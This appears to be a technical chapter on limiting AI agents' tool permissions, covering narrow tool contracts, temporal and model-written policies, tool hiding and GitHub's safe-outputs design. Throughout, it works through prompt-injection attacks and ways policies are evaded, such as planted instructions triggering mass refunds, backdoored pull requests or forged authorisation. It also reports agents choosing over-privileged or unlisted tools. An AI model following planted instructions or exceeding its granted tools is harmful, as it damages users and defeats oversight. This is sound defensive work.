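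Requests in this contract cannot specify an amount, so as long as the handler works, the contract is safe by construction against refunds above the purchase price and second refunds. For example, twenty calls for the 40-dollar order refund a total of 40 dollars.

The proof now depends on the handler's code, and a few ordinary bugs would invalidate it. If the handler checks for an earlier refund and adds its own record in separate steps, two simultaneous calls can both find no refund and both pay. The database prevents this by enforcing the one-entry rule in step 3. If the payment service pays but its reply is lost, a retry pays again unless the service recognises the reference as a repeat. A handler that reads the list price instead of the discounted price refunds too much on every discounted order.

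The narrow tool also limits neither the size of each refund nor the total refunded, both of which the gateway policy at least partly controlled. It will refund a 3,000-dollar laptop in full. If a planted instruction makes the agent refund every order that its caller may touch, and there are 10,000 orders averaging 40 dollars, the refunds total 400,000 dollars. The 500-dollar limit now has to be enforced in the handler, where the price is available, because the request no longer contains an amount for Cedar to check at the gateway.

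The narrow contract is also less useful. `refund_order` can't refund one item out of three or make a ten-dollar goodwill payment for a late delivery. The developer could add `refund_item(order_id, item_id)`, and the handler could again look up the price. A goodwill payment has no price to look up, so the agent has to propose an amount and something has to check it. The handler is the better place for that check because it can compare the amount with what remains unrefunded on the order.

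### Rules that need a memory

Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that auditing and automated analysis of Cedar policies rely on this property. But it also means that Cedar can't express "one refund per order", because the second request to refund an order can be identical to the first, and a check with no memory must allow both or refuse both. A limit on the day's total has the same problem. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and named such limits on totals and enforcement while the agent runs as the two main gaps in agent authorisation.

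In the summer of 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which Brooker helped develop. The language adds memory to Cedar. The gateway records an event when it authorises a request, another when the tool returns a result, and an error event when a call fails or the gateway refuses it. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier event, count events or add up a value across them.

This is enough for Brooker's first rule, at least for full refunds. An operator could permit a refund only if an earlier order lookup had returned the same order number and amount, so the agent could no longer make up the price. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a similar rule, which lets an agent transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned.

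The second rule is harder, partly because calls can overlap. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ, an agent sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once under a limit of 5,000. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. But if a refund policy counts requests and the payment service fails after the gateway has authorised a refund, that request still counts, so the policy refuses the legitimate retry. AWS's sample rule for an approval that covers one transfer checks only completed transfers, so two transfers sent together could apparently both use the same approval.

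According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session, so a customer who gets a refund on Monday could get another on Wednesday. The caller supplies the session's identifier and can reset a count by starting a new session, so AWS warns that a rate limit of this kind is "not a security control against a determined caller". The agent could reset the count this way if the model's own code sets the identifier, but not if the trusted program around it does. Changing a temporal policy also ends open sessions, and the new ones start with an empty history.

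Dogwood rules don't support Cedar's formal analysis, which is why AWS made a separate language instead of extending Cedar. They suit limits on what an agent does within a single task, such as a budget per conversation or a ban on outside messages after the agent has read confidential data. An order's refund status must outlast the task, so it is better kept in the order database.

### Policies that a model writes for each task

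A person can write a refund agent's rules in advance, but the right permissions for a general assistant change with each task. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `send_money` tool, which an assistant needs when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week" but should not use when the user wants a summary of the inbox.

Their system, Sapien, has a language model write a new policy for each task. The model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, not emails or web pages, so an attacker who controls those can't influence the first policy. The model drafts the policy, criticises the draft against a checklist and produces a final version, without human review. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

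A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls in a notation based on regular expressions, a way of describing patterns in text. For the refund, the agent must first list last week's transactions. It may then send money only if the recipient is a sender on that list and the amount also appears there. The enforcer stores the result of the first call so it can check the second. It refuses any call that doesn't continue a permitted sequence and returns the condition that failed, so the agent can try again.

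Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my TODO list", can't be fully specified in advance. For these, the policy contains a gap that the model fills after the agent has fetched the list. Some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, have no exact test. For these, the policy can send a narrow yes-or-no question to another model. A prompt injection might manipulate that model's answer, but the answer can only add to the restrictions that the code enforces.

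To test security, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker completely controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 mostly short office, travel and banking tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools, also written by a model for each task, ruled out 83 to 87 per cent. For Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and more than 600 tools, the researchers chose attacks that misuse the tools a task needs. Sapien ruled out 65 per cent of these 212 attacks, and the list ruled out 32 per cent.

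Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as with no policy. They finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and their success rate on Toolathlon stayed within four per cent. These runs included no attacks, so each refusal was either wrong or stopped a mistake by the agent. On Toolathlon, Sapien refused about two calls per task, and the agent got past 84 per cent of the refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, it refused only 54 calls in 388 runs, but 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed, because the refused call was usually the one that carried out the task. Writing the policies also takes time. An average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without.

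In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model writes most of the rules before deployment, using tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. A solver called Z3 then searches for a situation in which the rules would allow something that a stated safety requirement prohibits. If Z3 finds one, the model revises the rules. If none exists, an administrator reviews the rules, which then stay fixed. Only the list of tools and resources that a task may use is created anew from each user's request.

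Z3 can search every situation because ActGov describes each one with a short form. Each question on the form, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source, has a fixed set of possible answers. Code fills in some answers and a language model fills in others, but the proof doesn't cover whether those answers are true. If the model records an account number from a malicious email as the user's own, the verified rules will be applied correctly to false information.

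Shi, He and colleagues had earlier proposed a more direct approach in *Progent* (2025), where policies allow or forbid individual tool calls according to the tool's name and arguments. A person can write the policies, or a model can write them from the user's request. After a tool call, a model also judges whether the rules should change in light of the result and, if so, writes the change.

Zhang and colleagues ran Progent and ActGov against the same planted instructions. These are their results with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which legitimate tasks often depend on instructions from third parties:

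| Benchmark | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | ActGov | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Progent | 81.6% | 79.9% | 0.8% |
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | ActGov | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Progent | 21.7% | 24.3% | 1.4% |

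Progent did well on AgentDojo, where it completed more tasks than ActGov with this model, though fewer with the other three. On AgentDyn it blocked most of the useful work with every model. These measurements come from a competitor, and ActGov had the advantage of training on half of each benchmark's attack cases. The attack figures also aren't comparable with Sapien's, which count the attacks that would remain possible if the model resisted none of them. The figures here measure how often particular planted texts worked on a particular model, which resisted more than 90% of them even without a defence.

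### When the generated policy is wrong

A policy that is too strict usually becomes apparent when a task fails. One of Sapien's policies required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database had "London Luxury". Another rejected a change to a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order and the bank's records listed a one-time payment. The model had written both conditions without seeing the data, a restriction that keeps attackers' text away from it.

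ActGov's rules were too strict on unfamiliar work. When Zhang and colleagues used the rules from AgentDojo on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10 per cent of its tasks, down from 76.7 per cent with no defence. A company that added a new set of tools would probably have to repeat the preparation. Human review seems to matter too. In a reduced version with less training data, half as many rounds of revision and no reviewer, task completion with DeepSeek fell from 60 to 53 per cent. With rules drafted by two other models, it fell to about 30 per cent.

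Loose policies are harder to notice because the task still succeeds. Tiffany and colleagues found one that restricted which scheduled payment the agent could edit but let it set any new recipient. In another, the model had misspelled a parameter's name, so the real parameter had no restriction. Such mistakes accounted for 16 per cent of the attacks that remained possible on Toolathlon and about 2 per cent on AgentDojo. Most of the rest depended on the content of a message or file, which no exact rule could check. Because each Sapien condition examines one argument, a refund policy that checked the recipient and the amount separately could let someone who had sent one dollar receive the 2,000 dollars that another person had sent.

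A vague request produces a loose policy even when the model makes no mistake. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have written, Sapien permits a reply to either, and one of them may be the attacker.

Updating the rules during a task gives attackers another opening. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a malicious tool result may lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. Sapien does not rewrite its rules after every call, but it is exposed in the same way when the user delegates a task to a page that an attacker can edit. Tiffany and colleagues counted those cases as successful attacks.

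They also found that how tightly a policy can restrict an agent depends on the tools it governs. A condition on the arguments of `send_money(recipient, amount)` greatly limits what can happen, while a condition on the text of an arbitrary Python program limits very little. Similarly, a model writing a policy for `process_refund` has to get the order, the amount and the number of calls right. For `refund_order` it only has to get the order right, because the handler controls the other two.

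## Showing an agent only some of the available tools

Leaving a tool out of the list that the model receives is a simpler restriction than a policy on the tool's arguments. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where developers keep code in projects called repositories. If the user logs in with one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens, GitHub's MCP server gives the assistant about 40 tools. Sixteen of them can write, and they work in every repository the user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs two read-only tools.

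### Hiding a tool, refusing a call and removing authority

Leaving a tool out of the list only hides it from the model. If the server still accepts calls to the tool, a model that guesses its name can use it. GitHub publishes its tool names, so a model may have seen them in training, and an attacker can put one in a planted instruction. Models also make up tool names on their own. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the small model Llama-3.1-8B called tools that weren't on its list in 96 of 544 scenarios, typically after a first tool had failed.

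If a server hides a tool and also refuses calls to it, an agent that guesses the tool's name will get an error. But the server can refuse only calls that pass through it. An agent with a command line and access to the GitHub token can send the same request to GitHub from another client, unless the token lacks the permission.

GitHub's server lets users combine these measures. It groups its tools into toolsets and by default enables those for repositories, issues and pull requests (proposed changes to code). Users can add other toolsets or choose individual tools. In one configuration GitHub (2025) describes, the agent gets the whole pull request toolset but only `issue_write` from the issues toolset. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* also lists a read-only mode and a setting that excludes named tools. With the version GitHub hosts, the client sends these choices in headers or in the URL,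 so another client with the same token can leave them out.

The tools that GitHub's server shows an agent depend on the type of token the user logs in with. With an older "classic" token, the server looks up the token's scopes and hides tools that need scopes the token lacks (GitHub, 2026). With a newer fine-grained token, which can cover a single repository, the server shows every tool and GitHub's API enforces the permissions. The agent may then waste calls on tools that the token doesn't permit, but it can't get more access by guessing a tool's name or using a second client.

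### Agents that choose more power than they need

A general assistant's token usually has to cover many tasks, so the model still chooses among tools of different power. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa argue that agents often choose badly. They cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), in which 6 of 11 models picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. Yang and colleagues tested the models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools that can all complete it, three of which have more power than necessary. For instance, the agent can change an employee's manager through the personnel system's normal form or by writing directly to the employee database. Yang and colleagues counted a failure when the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. The failure rate was below 10 per cent for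 Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, and 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B.

These rates depend heavily on the test making the first call to each ordinary tool fail with a temporary error. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, compared with 13 tasks where it chose one after one ordinary tool had failed and 35 where it chose one after two had failed. When Parkinson and colleagues ran the tasks without failures, two Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1 and 6.1 per cent of them. The 30 per cent figure therefore describes agents whose tools are failing and is a poor guide to how agents behave under normal conditions. Failures aren't the only trigger. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark without attacks, found that models used tools with access to many resources when they could have called a narrower tool several times. They also chose a more powerful tool just because it had an optional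 feature that the narrower one lacked.

Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added a note to each tool's description giving its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10. On Qwen3.5-397B, early use of powerful tools fell from 38.4 to 19.1 per cent, but mostly because the model delayed using them. It tried each ordinary tool once and then used the powerful one, although a second call to any ordinary tool would have worked. When the researchers also instructed it to prefer low privileges and retry, it completed 51.1 per cent of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8 per cent. For five of the eight models, no combination of notes and instructions raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool above a third.

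### AgentWarden: a tool list for each kind of task

AgentWarden makes part of this choice for the model. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, built it for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that gives every session at least 15 tools. These include `exec`, which runs shell commands, and `sessions_spawn`, which starts further agents. An agent summarising a document gets all of them and typically uses one. AgentWarden narrows the choice as follows:

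1. A small language model reads the user's first message and assigns the session to a type, such as summarising, web research or email. If it is less than 70 per cent confident, the session gets a short read-only list.
2. AgentWarden writes a new `AGENTS.md`, a file that OpenClaw includes in the model's instructions. For a summary, the file names the session's purpose and four tools, which read files, web pages and stored memories.
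3. It writes the other tools into a deny list in OpenClaw's configuration, and OpenClaw refuses calls to them.
4. A proxy between OpenClaw and the model inspects the tool calls in each reply. It always removes calls to `exec`, `sessions_spawn` and `subagents`, and it looks for dangerous arguments, such as the location of stored keys. The small model from step 1 then judges the calls that pass these rules, except those to tools known to be safe.

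Sidik and Rokach's main idea is that an agent cannot misuse a tool it hasn't been shown. Step 2 relies on that idea, while steps 3 and 4 protect the user when it fails. The restrictions also make agents somewhat less useful. For example, an agent on a "code execution" task can read, write and edit files but cannot run them.

In a batch of 500 generated tasks, 100 of them adversarial, the proxy blocked 26 per cent of 447 tool calls, including all 70 calls to `exec` and all 8 to `sessions_spawn`. It also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write a script. Sidik and Rokach trace these errors to the small model's training data, in which 95 per cent of the examples were calls that should be blocked. They count 92 of the adversarial tasks as neutralised, but the agent's own model refused 54 of those before AgentWarden had anything to block.

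AgentWarden made almost no difference on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, where attacks succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time without it and 88.9 per cent with it. Sidik and Rokach explain that the attacks arrive in tool results, whereas AgentWarden governs tool calls. This explanation is incomplete, because an attack does damage only when the agent makes a tool call the attacker wanted. A likelier reason is that the attacks use the same tools as the legitimate tasks, such as those for sending a message or a payment, so a list of tools chosen for the task has to include them.

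Sidik and Rokach also trained a policy to choose the tools, rewarding it for completed tasks and for a high ratio of tools used to tools shown. A list containing only `exec` gets a perfect ratio if the agent uses it. The ratio averaged 0.053 without AgentWarden and 0.557 in 20 live sessions with the trained policy. The paper gives this gain as 337 per cent in one place and 952 per cent in another, but only the second figure matches the averages. In production tests, both trained versions of the policy showed the agent only `memory_search`, whatever the task, and AgentWarden had to return to fixed lists. Those lists were already fairly effective, cutting the average number of tools shown from 13 to 5.8 in a separate test, compared with 4.5 for the trained policy.

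Another weakness is that the proxy can check only what the model writes. When Sidik and Rokach tried a different runtime, DeepAgents, one of its components ran shell commands on the host without any tool call appearing in the model's replies. Another model wrote its calls as XML inside ordinary text, so the proxy needed a separate parser to find them. Checking calls where the tools run would cover every call, in the form the runtime is about to execute.

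### Choosing the tools again at every step

AgentWarden bases its list of tools on the user's first message, so the list can be wrong once the user asks for something else. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes choosing the tools again before every step. Its method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), needs a description of each tool that states the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its risk level (low, medium or high). Riskier tools also require facts that count as authorisation. For example, `send_email` is high-risk and requires `recipient_confirmed`.

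RACG first looks for the cheapest chain of tools from the known facts to the goal, where

cost of a chain = number of tools + λ × total risk

and low, medium and high risk count as 0, 1 and 4. At the default λ = 2, a single high-risk tool costs 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so RACG prefers a chain of up to eight low-risk tools. From the tools F that could come next on the chosen chain, it shows the model only

{t in F : risk(t) = low, or auth(t) ⊆ s}

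where auth(t) is the authorisation that tool t needs and s is the set of facts established so far. If no tool qualifies, RACG shows one that can establish a missing authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If there is no such tool either, it stops and asks for help.

An agent replying to an email therefore sees the tools for searching, reading and drafting in turn, and `send_email` only at the end. An agent summarising the email never sees `send_email`, so it has no tool for following a planted instruction to forward the message.

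Iyer and Babu tested this on RiskGate, their own benchmark of 182 tasks and 100 tools. Their simulated agent was a worst case that obeyed every planted instruction if the tool was on its list. It completed all the tasks under each of these methods:

| Tools shown | Risky tools visible per step | Planted calls that succeeded | Estimated tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 29,875 |
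| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% | 3,414 |
| Every tool that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% | 2,464 |
| Next tool on the shortest chain | 0.20 | 25% | 1,252 |
| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 1,350 |

Usefulness depended on λ. At λ = 0.5, RACG preferred risky shortcuts it was not authorised to take, and half the tasks that needed authorisation failed.

Seven hosted language models gave the same 25 and 0 per cent as the simulated agent in the last two rows. The results are this uniform because of the benchmark's design, in which a quarter of the attacked tasks contained a risky shortcut and Iyer and Babu assume that the server refuses calls to any tool outside the current list. The 0 per cent result therefore depends on refusing calls as well as hiding tools. Iyer and Babu haven't tested RACG on AgentDojo, where AgentWarden's benefit nearly disappeared. RACG also doesn't check the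 arguments passed to the tools it shows.

Its protection also depends on where the authorising facts come from. When Iyer and Babu allowed these facts to be forged through planted text, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 25 per cent. In the benchmark, `read_email` supplies both `recipient_confirmed` and `deletion_approved`, so reading a message counts as approval to delete it. Iyer and Babu specify that these facts must come from verified metadata or the user's actions, never from the message text. Even so, a mail assistant whose owner wants to keep every message would need a stricter test of approval.

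### Permissions on loan

AgentWarden and RACG leave the credential unchanged, whereas Parkinson and colleagues propose changing it during the task, in a scheme they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a few permissions and borrows others from a trusted issuer, which creates short-lived credentials. Each loan uses part of a budget that slowly refills, and the model sees how much it would use before choosing a tool. This amount rises with the permission's power, with repeated requests, and as the session approaches a combination of permissions that the organisation's security team has forbidden.

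In one worked example, an assistant fixing a failed build is charged 1.5 units a minute to read the code and 12 units a minute to read and write it. It reads for 14 minutes, then borrows write access for the last six, for a total of 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for the full 20 minutes would have used 240. Even if the charges don't affect what the model borrows, the issuer takes the permissions back when the loan expires or the budget runs out.

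The example is a simulation with illustrative parameters, and the scheme as a whole is untested. The later experiment with privilege notes tested only the effect of telling a model how much privilege its tools carry. The scheme also assumes that the issuer controls every credential the agent can reach, including those kept by tool servers. Parkinson and colleagues consider this the most demanding assumption.

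### When the provider changes the tools

A tool list that suits a task may no longer suit it after an update. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) added tools that run automated workflows, publish snippets of text and rearrange sub-issues. It also extended the existing tool `update_pull_request` so that it can request reviewers and switch a pull request between draft and ready.

An allowlist of tool names would have kept out all the new tools, but not the new effects of `update_pull_request`, because its name hadn't changed. A developer who had allowed that tool so an agent could correct titles would now have an agent that could also ask colleagues for reviews.

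A denylist has both problems. If a developer had excluded every write tool that existed in July, the tools for adding and removing sub-issues would still have appeared in August without anyone deciding to allow them. AgentWarden may have a similar gap. Its trained policy chooses among 17 known tools, and OpenClaw receives a list of which of them to deny. Unless AgentWarden also checks OpenClaw's current tool list, any tool outside those 17 would be missing from the agent's instructions but still callable.

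A category rule such as "all read tools" admits new reading tools and keeps out new writing tools, if someone has classified them correctly. This is convenient, but it can expose more data. For example, the August update let agents follow the logs of automated workflows, which a developer who had approved reading issues might not have wanted. Providers can also add tools to a toolset, and GitHub's `all` setting includes every available toolset. If an existing reading tool gains the ability to write, the rule still admits it until someone reclassifies it.

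Developers who run the server themselves can stay on one version and compare the tool definitions before updating. This would show a new argument, but not a change in the code behind an unchanged definition. If the provider hosts the server, the change may arrive before anyone can review it. A narrow handler is less exposed to such changes. If it accepts only a pull request number and a title and builds the request itself, the agent cannot fill in a new field for reviewers.

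### Checking a tool's label

To apply a rule for "all read tools", a filter has to identify which tools only read. MCP servers can label tools as read-only, but whoever wrote the tool also wrote the label, which may be deliberately false or, like the name of the database tool `read_query`, mistaken.

Careful people also disagree about classifications. An independent rater classified 150 of the tools in ToolPrivBench as read, write or administer, and agreed with Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues' labels 82 per cent of the time. In most of the disagreements, the rater chose "administer" where the original label was "write". Iyer and Babu's two annotators disagreed about whether creating an email draft was low or medium risk. They settled such cases by choosing the higher level, since a label that is too high only adds an authorisation step.

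A wrong label does less harm when the agent treats it as advice than when a filter applies it as a rule. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30 per cent of their cost labels with random numbers, the labels still had most of their effect on two Qwen models. But a filter that admits every tool labelled "read" always admits a tool that can write data if it has been mislabelled "read".

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest having a language model propose the labels and ordinary software check them. The software would compare each label with the permissions the tool requests and, if the source code is available, work out whether the tool can reach a write or network operation. A developer who cannot see the code can run the server with a read-only credential, so that the service refuses any change. This does not stop the server from using other credentials it has or sending the data it reads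 somewhere else.

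## GitHub Agentic Workflows: write requests carried out by a separate job

A read-only credential is enough for an agent that summarises issues, but an agent that fixes documentation or sorts bug reports also has to make changes. GitHub Agentic Workflows lets such an agent run with read-only access to the repository. The agent records the changes as requests, and after it exits, a separate job with write permission carries them out. GitHub calls these requests safe outputs.

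The system runs on GitHub Actions, which starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or task). By default, all the parts of an Actions job trust each other. According to GitHub's March 2026 post *Under the hood*, an agent that follows a planted instruction in that setting could read credentials from configuration files, interfere with MCP servers and send data to any host. GitHub therefore designed the system assuming that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach.

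### One issue, from request to creation

A workflow's author describes the task in ordinary language in a text file and puts the settings at the top. These settings allow up to three new issues per run and attach two labels to each:

```
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    max: 3
    labels: [automated, ai]
```

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes how a request like this moves through the system. GitHub still calls it a working draft and revises it often. Version 1.29.8 appeared on 1 October 2026.

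1. Before the run, a compiler turns the author's file into an Actions workflow and generates a tool called `create_issue`. The tool requires a title and a body and accepts a few optional arguments, such as labels.
2. The agent reads the repository, finds a memory leak and calls the tool with a title, a description and two labels.
3. An MCP server running beside the agent checks the arguments against the schema, adds the request as one line in a file and replies "success". Nothing in the repository has changed yet.
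4. When the agent has finished, its job uploads the file to GitHub's storage for workflow files.
5. A second job, which has permission to write issues, downloads the file. It checks each request's structure, counts the requests, cleans their text, checks which repository they target and looks up any other issues they refer to. Only then does it call GitHub's API to create the issue.

According to *Safe Outputs*, GitHub's reference for workflow authors, the reply in step 3 confirms only that the server has recorded the request. An agent could therefore report that it had filed an issue, even if the second job later rejected the request.

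The second job repeats the server's checks because the file comes from the untrusted side, where an attacker might have altered it. The earlier checks are useful because they return an error while the agent can still correct its request.

Since 7 August 2026, GitHub has required the second job to build each request only from the fields the contract declares and to drop anything else the agent adds. The job therefore composes its own request, like the handler behind the `archive` tool. Under the same revision, trusted code calculates patch sizes and file checksums from the files themselves instead of relying on the agent's figures.

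### Where the credentials are

Because an agent that reached the handler's token could bypass the contract, GitHub keeps that token out of the agent's job. If W is the set of credentials that can write to GitHub, GitHub requires that

for every moment t while the agent runs: credentials(agent, t) ∩ W = ∅

The rule covers environment variables, leaked files and every other route. An attacker who fully controls the agent can still only add requests to the file.

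The second job should also have only the permissions its operations need. Creating issues requires `issues: write`, for example, but not permission to change code. Workflow authors can also give each type of operation its own GitHub App, which is a program identity with separate permissions. The token used to post comments then can't start other workflows.

An agent also needs other credentials, such as the token for the language model it runs on. GitHub keeps that token in a separate container, in a proxy that handles the agent's calls to the model. A gateway in another container holds the credentials for MCP servers. The post states the goal of giving the agent no access to secrets, whereas the specification lets it have a read-only token.

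That goal conflicts with coding agents' need for compilers, scripts and the repository's files. GitHub compromises by giving the agent read-only access to the host machine's whole file system except for selected paths, which are hidden. This works like a denylist, so the agent could still read a secret in a place that nobody thought to hide.

Moving the credential to another program also creates a deputy that the agent might confuse, as the user at Tymshare confused the compiler. When an agent proposes a code change, a program with a GitHub token has to find the right copy of the repository in a workspace where the agent can write. On 23 September 2026, GitHub added a threat to the specification in which the agent plants a folder whose settings falsely claim that it belongs to a permitted repository. The settings might also name a program, which would then run where it could access the token.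 GitHub's remedy is to check the workflow compiler's list of folders before searching the workspace, and to search only with a command that runs no programs from the folder.

The specification is inconsistent about this threat. In its overview, the MCP server sits beside the agent and has no access to GitHub's API, but in its description of the threat, that server holds the GitHub token. Anyone relying on the separation would want to know which token this is and what it permits.

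### Counts and targets

The second job counts each type of operation separately, and most types have a default limit of one per run. If the agent exceeds a limit, the job rejects every request of that type. An agent that asks to create four issues under a limit of three gets none. GitHub chose this rule so that a run never leaves a half-finished set of changes. The rule also means a planted instruction could block three legitimate issues by making the agent request a fourth.

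Operations on existing items have a target setting as well. The default is `triggering`, which means the issue, pull request or discussion that started the workflow. The job takes the item's number from GitHub's record of the event and ignores any number the agent supplies. The workflow's author can instead set the target to a specific number, or to `*` to let the agent choose.

GitHub did not add this rule to the specification for labels and issue updates until 12 September 2026. Nine days later, it required regression tests for target checks. A job that hides comments must check the kind of item as well as its number, because issues and discussions are numbered separately. If it checked only the number, an agent working on issue 42 could hide comments in discussion 42.

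The specification contradicts itself about requests for other repositories. According to its security section, these are refused unless an allowlist names the repository, but its configuration section describes an empty allowlist as imposing "no cross-repository restrictions". Workflow authors can avoid this ambiguity by listing the permitted repositories. A list for one operation replaces the general list, so it can admit a repository that the general list leaves out.

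### Cleaning free text

An issue's title and body are typed fields, but the type is only "string". The schema controls where the agent's text goes and leaves its wording open. The second job therefore passes the text through a filter. Among other things, it

- removes invisible characters and links that use unusual protocols,
- disables a command such as `/close` at the start of the text, which another program might obey,
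- breaks mentions of people whom the author hasn't approved, and
- removes links to sites outside an allowlist, if the author has set one.

The allowlist for links is empty by default, and an empty list means GitHub does not filter links by site. A separate scan checks for passwords and keys, but GitHub warns that it may miss secrets in new formats.

This filter can misread its input, as the SQL checks did. It leaves code samples alone because changes could break them. If the job and GitHub's website differ on where a sample begins or ends, the filter will skip text that the website displays as an ordinary paragraph. The specification describes the cleaning process in two places and lists different steps in each, which makes such mismatches more likely.

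Text can also contain instructions to GitHub itself. If a pull request's description contains certain phrases, GitHub closes an issue when someone merges the request. An agent with no tool for closing issues can therefore cause one to close by writing such a phrase.

### What a compromised agent could still do

Suppose an author wants an agent to respond to new issues with a comment and, where it can, a fix. The settings allow three pull requests, the limit that GitHub uses as an example in its post, and one comment:

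```
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 3
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

An attacker opens an issue containing instructions, and the agent follows every one of them. With the other settings at their defaults, this is what the attacker can get from one run:

| The agent tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| Open three pull requests with harmful code | The job opens them |
| Open a fourth | The job rejects all four |
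| Comment on the attacker's issue | The job posts one comment of up to 65,536 characters and 50 links |
| Comment on a different issue | The job posts the comment on the attacker's issue |
| Merge code, delete a branch or close an issue directly | No tool exists for this |
| Open an issue | No tool exists for this, but two other operations can lead to one |

Pull requests are the most serious risk. The agent controls both the code and the description the reviewer reads, so it could present a back door as a fix for the reported bug. The main protection is the person who decides whether to merge. The job also opens pull requests as drafts by default, although the tool has an argument for changing that. A check on protected files can redirect some patches, such as one that changes a project's list of dependencies.

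According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, pull requests made this way don't start the project's automated tests by default. This keeps the agent's code from running in those tests before anyone has read it, but it can leave the reviewer without test results. The patch can also be long, since the default size limit is 1,024 kilobytes.

The last row of the table shows that the workflow allows more than the two operations the author listed. If the job can't create a pull request, it opens an issue with a link to the branch instead. Every workflow with safe outputs also includes a tool called `report_incomplete`, which the agent uses to report that a technical failure stopped its work. By default, this report opens or updates a tracking issue. To prevent new issues, the author has to turn off both behaviours.

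The limits also apply to each run separately, and these settings don't limit the number of runs. If anyone can start the workflow by opening an issue, an attacker who opens 100 issues can make the workflow create up to 300 pull requests and 100 comments.

A threat-detection step can examine the agent's output before the second job acts on it. In warn mode, GitHub stops flagged requests to merge or close something, but flagged pull requests and comments still go ahead with a prominent caution attached. Warn mode therefore wouldn't stop either of the operations in the sample.

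An attacker may also want the agent to do nothing, and no limit on write requests prevents this. For example, if the workflow responds to reports of security problems, a planted instruction could make the agent ignore a genuine report and log that it found nothing to do.

GitHub acknowledges much of this. It says the remaining risk from prompt injection is "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content within configured limits", and it recommends monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review. The specification rates several defences as highly effective but gives no test results to support those ratings.

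This risk remains because the contract allows free text. The effect of a comment depends on who reads it, unlike the effect of archiving a message. A maintainer might follow a link to a fake login page, or another agent with broader permissions might read the comment and obey it. If the handler works, the sample contract is safe by construction against deleting a branch, but nobody could prove that a comment will never mislead a reader.

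### A narrow contract for writing and filters for the rest

The declared operations cover only what the agent may write. The agent reads issues, code and pull requests through a filtered view, provided by GitHub's MCP server in read-only mode. If an author supplies a personal access token that covers other repositories, the agent can read those too.

A firewall also limits network access to listed hosts, so the workflow's author has to judge whether each host could receive stolen data. An agent with a command line can send any request to a permitted host, and the contract for safe outputs does not restrict these requests.

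By default, GitHub restricts workflows in which an agent reads from a private repository and writes to a public one. The workflow's author can turn this restriction off, but the compiler then issues a warning or, in strict mode, rejects the workflow.

The second job also has excess authority. To open a pull request, it has to create a branch and commit to it, so it needs permission to change the repository's contents. A faulty handler could change other branches with the same permission, unless GitHub's branch rules prevented it.

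An error in the handler's code can also let a request bypass a check. Some requests to close an issue go through a newer part of GitHub's API that allows for review. Version 1.29.8 of the specification forbids the handler from retrying through the older route after the newer one rejects a request, because the retry would skip the review. The handler may use the older route only if the response indicates that the newer one might be unavailable.

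### Settings that widen the contract

Suppose a workflow may close one issue in a repository with 2,000 open issues. With the default target, a compromised agent can close only the issue that started the run. With `*` as the target, it can close any one of the 2,000, and if the workflow's author also raises the limit to 20, it can close any 20. Neither change adds a tool, so the agent's tool list looks almost the same.

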